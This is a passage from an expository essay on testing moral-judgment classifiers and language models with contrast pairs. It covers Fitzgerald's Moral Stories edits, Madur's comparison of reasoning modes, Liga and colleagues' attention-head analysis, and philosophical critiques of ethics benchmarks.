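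The number of pairs also matters. If a classifier gets 85 of 100 independent pairs right, its true rate could easily be from 77% to 91%. Comparing results on the same pairs before and after a revision is more sensitive. Suppose accuracy on the same 100 pairs rises from 40% to 55% because the classifier now gets 20 pairs right that it previously got wrong, and 5 wrong that it previously got right. If the revision had no real effect, each of these 25 changes would be equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, and the chance of 20 or more improvements would be about 0.2%.

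### Fitzgerald's edits to Moral Stories

Fitzgerald's contrast set for Moral Stories is an early test with several kinds of edit. Each story has a social norm, a situation, an intention, an action and a consequence. Fitzgerald edited the first 333 rows in four ways and tested a classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The classifier got 99.55% of the 2,000 original test items right.

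| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the norm with an irrelevant or misleading one | no | 333 | 98.2% |
| State or imply a verdict in the text | no | 328 | 71.7% |
| Change the names or genders | no | 324 | 100% |
| Change a fact of the story | yes | 188 | 51.6% |

Average accuracy across all four kinds was about 84%. It was high mainly because most of the edits were not supposed to change the verdict, so a classifier could get those cases right by ignoring the edits.

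Only the last row concerns diverging pairs. The classifier got nearly all the original stories right, and each edit reversed the correct label, so a classifier that ignored every edit would have scored close to zero. The score of 51.6% therefore means that this one changed its verdict on about half of the stories, though the score on its own looks like guessing. Fitzgerald doesn't report pair accuracy, but it must have been about 51% if the classifier did as well on the unedited versions as on the test set.

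Accuracy also depended on what Fitzgerald changed. It was 71% for 35 changes of setting, 51% for 107 changes of behaviour, 53% for 15 changes of occupation, and 26% for 23 changes of object. In one of the object edits, a child gives her classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones. Fitzgerald suggests that the classifier overlooks objects because its training stories present the setting and the behaviour more prominently. But with only 23 items, the true figure for objects could be from about 13% to 46%. He also chose the new labels himself and doesn't mention checking them with other judges.

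The second row shows a different fault. In 227 items, Fitzgerald added a false verdict to the text, such as by saying that Sam behaved "morally" when he shot a man who took his parking space. Accuracy fell to 77%. When a verdict was only implied, accuracy fell to 59%, but some of these edits may also have changed the facts. One edit turns "throwing away children's clothes" into throwing away clothes that could have gone to poor children. A reader could reasonably think worse of the second act, and Fitzgerald acknowledges that the two phrases may not describe the same thing.

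### More recent models

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current language models are far larger and most people use them without training them on a collection like Moral Stories. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning off or at its minimum ("instant") and with reasoning turned up ("thinking"). Two parts of the experiment vary the text in a controlled way.

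In the first test, Madur wrote ten scenarios in two wordings each. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten, in both instant and thinking modes. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each went from ten consistent pairs to nine. In the second test, ten scenarios each had three versions with different demographic details, such as nationality, race or gender. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict between versions in three scenarios in instant mode and in one with thinking. GPT-5.5 went from two to one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at one. Thinking didn't make any of the five models less consistent on this second test.

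These differences amount to one or two scenarios each, so they are weak evidence about whether thinking helps. Some of the demographic details, such as a criminal record or an occupation, could also be morally relevant, so changing the verdict because of them may not be a mistake. Above all, both parts contain only pairs that are supposed to get the same verdict. A model that condemned everything would be perfectly consistent on them, so they cannot show that a model has learned a distinction. Madur measured consistency and did not collect correct verdicts, so nobody can calculate pair accuracy from these results.

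### Moral content, judgment or a cue word

A classifier that passes every test so far might still have learned nothing specific to morality and only detect that one description sounds worse than another. Talat, Blix and colleagues noticed that Delphi, a program trained to give moral judgments on short texts, answers "It's bad" to drinking soy milk if one is allergic to soy. That answer is good advice but not a moral judgment.

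Liga and colleagues looked for the source of such verdicts inside 14 openly available models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A prompt like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component of the model that changes how the sentence continues could be responding to any of these.

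They scored each verdict by adding the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". A pair's *gap* is the difference between the scores of its two versions. They then studied *attention heads*, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current position. To test a head, they ran the model on the worse version, such as mocking a crying child, but replaced that head's output with its output on the better version, comforting the child. The head's effect is the resulting change in the score.

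#### Choosing the heads

Liga and colleagues first searched using 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive ones, such as a pair about the weather in Paris in summer and in winter. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of the 512 attention heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs. These heads may not be specific to morality, because the descriptive pairs also ended in a different phrase, such as "is typically", and had different answer words. When the researchers compared moral pairs with pairs about other norms, all ending in "is morally" and with the same answer words, the average effect on the moral pairs was only 1.03 times the effect on the other pairs, compared with 2.25 times in the first search.

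Some pairs produce large effects in every head, so they converted each effect into a share. If *e*(*i*, *h*) is the effect of head *h* on pair *i*, its share is

|*e*(*i*, *h*)| / Σ |*e*(*i*, *h*′)|,

where the sum is over all the heads in the model. The shares for each pair add up to 1, so a pair with large effects no longer makes every head look important.

A third problem is that, for each model, they kept the ten heads with the largest difference between moral and descriptive pairs, and choosing heads this way exaggerates the difference. If 500 people each toss a coin 20 times, the ten with the most tails will average about 15, but they will average about 10 when they toss again. Researchers who test heads on the same pairs they used to choose them get results inflated by luck in the same way. The choice of pairs also contributes, because any two sets distribute their effects across heads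 somewhat differently, and heads chosen on one set will tend to show a larger difference on that set.

#### Testing them on new pairs

Liga and colleagues therefore wrote new pairs, which five people rated without knowing the intended categories. They kept 227:

| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Prudential | 37 | inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
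| Etiquette | 22 | greeting or avoiding the host of a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | trimming or hacking a mansion's hedges |
| Epistemic (about evidence) | 24 | verifying or trusting a surprising statistic |
| Descriptive | 40 | a harvest after steady rain or severe drought |

The raters gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, and they gave the four kinds of pairs about other norms an average of 0.2. Each pair appeared both with and without the word "morally" at the end.

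If the ten heads in each model responded to moral content, they should have accounted for a larger share of the effect on the moral pairs than on the 107 pairs about other norms. With the word "morally", the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). Both results fall between 0.8 and 1.25, the range that Liga and colleagues had decided to treat as no meaningful preference before running any model on the new pairs.

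The heads don't respond only to the word "morally" either. Without it, their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads. They seem to help produce good-or-bad verdicts of every kind.

Liga and colleagues checked whether the first search had simply picked the wrong heads. They chose ten heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same for the pairs about other norms. With the word "morally", heads chosen on moral pairs favoured moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, and heads chosen on the other norms favoured those by 1.01. Without the word, the factors were 0.99 and 1.12. So the moral heads were no more specialised than the others.

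One result is weak evidence to the contrary. The prompts began with two example sentences, about a sunny day and a flat tyre. When Liga and colleagues removed these but kept "morally", the original heads had a share 1.12 times as large on moral pairs. But the ratio was still 1.08 when "socially" replaced "morally", so most of this small difference doesn't depend on a moral word.

The models also depend on these heads. Replacing the heads' output with its average removed a median of 23% of the gap on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms, with the word "morally" in the prompt. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, the same replacement removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while removing ten random heads removed 1% to 3%.

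#### A hidden second difference in the controls

The heads' share was about a fifth larger on pairs about other norms than on descriptive pairs, but this didn't show that they respond more to conduct than to facts, because every descriptive pair was about a thing, like the harvest, and the others were about people. Liga and colleagues then wrote 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about norms, so the whole difference was between people and things. With the word, the share on the new pairs was about halfway between the shares on the other two kinds, so judging conduct may matter a little there.

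Another method had given almost entirely misleading results because of the word "morally". A *sparse autoencoder* is a program that approximates a model's internal activity as a sum of a few learned patterns. Liga and colleagues trained or borrowed 14 of them and found patterns that were active on moral prompts but not on neutral ones. Most of these patterns simply detected the last word. They were 70% to 99% as active on descriptive prompts about things like the harvest as on moral prompts, provided the descriptive prompts ended in "is morally". They were nearly inactive on moral prompts without that word.

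#### What is specific to morality

The models do have information about which norm is at stake. When Liga and colleagues had them complete a phrase followed by "is a matter of", the most probable of the five standards agreed with the human raters on 81% to 92% of the prompts, whereas guessing would agree on 20%. The researchers also removed the internal activity associated with moral words from the eight smallest models. This reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight, and had less effect or none on other pairs.

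The strictest test uses two pairs, called twins, that differ only in who bears the consequences. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly imprudent. On 23 twins, the models' gap was larger for the moral version in 11 of 28 model-prompt combinations and smaller in none. A program trained on the models' internal activity picked out the moral version in 90% of the twins. But the neurons that seemed specific to moral pairs affected both versions about equally, so they probably respond more to the situation described than to the moral standard.

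A change to the shared heads that improves moral verdicts could easily alter verdicts about prudence and manners, which is a reason to include pairs of those kinds when checking a revised classifier for side effects.

The study doesn't establish how well the models judge, because the phrases were short and the main analysis included only pairs with a clear gap in the model's scores. When the prompt was just a phrase followed by "is", the models scored the better version higher in 94% to 97% of pairs, but this measures ranking, not pair accuracy. The heads also matter less when the model has to choose between two options labelled A and B. Removing them then did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs, and seven for other norms. A model may therefore use different components for the same distinction when the question format changes, so trainers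 should test a classifier in the format people will use.

### Whose verdicts the test measures

However good the controls are, the correct answers come from people. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object that a program trained on such answers can at best mimic the people who supplied them, as they were at the time. They compare this with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, where the average of many guesses can be very accurate because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. A majority's moral view can't be checked this way and may be a prejudice. Their example is hostility to Roma people, which is a majority view in parts of Europe.

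LaCroix and Luccioni go further and argue that benchmarking ethics is impossible. A benchmark needs correct answers, so anyone who claims to measure a program's ethics assumes that there are moral facts and that we can know them. Many philosophers deny this. Error theorists, for example, think all moral claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't take a side, but they think researchers have no right to assume an answer.

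A program can learn to recognise unicorns, although there are none, because it learns from pictures that do exist. LaCroix and Luccioni reject the comparison with morality for this reason, but people's moral verdicts exist too. Pair accuracy measures agreement with those verdicts, which is all that trainers need to find out whether a revision worked. If Anna decides that Jill may disconnect herself from Jack but may not kill him, we can test whether a classifier has learned Anna's distinction without knowing whether she is right. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because people then naturally ask whose values they are. A test report should therefore state who supplied the verdicts, and shouldn't present 95% pair accuracy as being morally right about 95% of the pairs.

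This answers the objection to the measurement, but not every objection to how people might use it. Talat and colleagues also argue that ethical views develop through debate and dissent, and that a program that issues verdicts leaves no room for either. A published set of pairs helps somewhat, because critics can object to particular verdicts. Suppose two cases differ only in whether a tenant is Roma, and the majority would let the landlord evict only the Roma tenant. Readers can see the prejudice in this pair much more easily than in thousands of unrelated cases. But the pair doesn't correct the prejudice unless somebody decides to label it as a matching pair, and the people affected by the program may have no say in that.

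LaCroix and Luccioni make another argument that doesn't depend on whether moral facts exist. The real world contains very many rare situations, and a program may behave badly in one that no test included. Adding new contexts to the test reduces this risk but can't remove it, so high pair accuracy is evidence about situations like those tested.

### Dilemmas as benchmarks

Many well-known contrast pairs come from philosophers' thought experiments, and LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that machine ethics misuses them. His main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. It had collected nearly 40 million responses by the time its results appeared. Shortly afterwards, three of the researchers proposed using people's votes to automate such decisions. LaCroix objects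 that the responses describe what people prefer, which doesn't show that a car ought to act on those preferences.

He also thinks that using dilemmas to check a program's answers is a category mistake. Philosophers write dilemmas to bring out a conflict between theories or intuitions and to focus attention on the features that produce it, not to test whether somebody knows the right answer. Utilitarians would divert the trolley in Switch and push the man in Push, because five deaths are worse than one. Most people would only divert the trolley. If a test labels diverting the trolley permissible and pushing the man impermissible, a program that consistently follows utilitarianism will fail it, and we will have learned nothing about whether the program is mistaken.

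This is a good reason to keep disputed dilemmas out of the score, but it doesn't count against contrast pairs in general. Jill's two killings are not a dilemma, and almost nobody disputes the verdicts. The pair also directs attention to one feature, as LaCroix says a thought experiment should.

Disputed pairs can still be informative if nobody marks the answers as right or wrong. A trainer could give a classifier both Push and the version in which the man falls through a trapdoor, and record whether its verdict changes. If it does, the classifier is responding to physical contact or to something that comes with it. The trainer can then ask people whether they want that.
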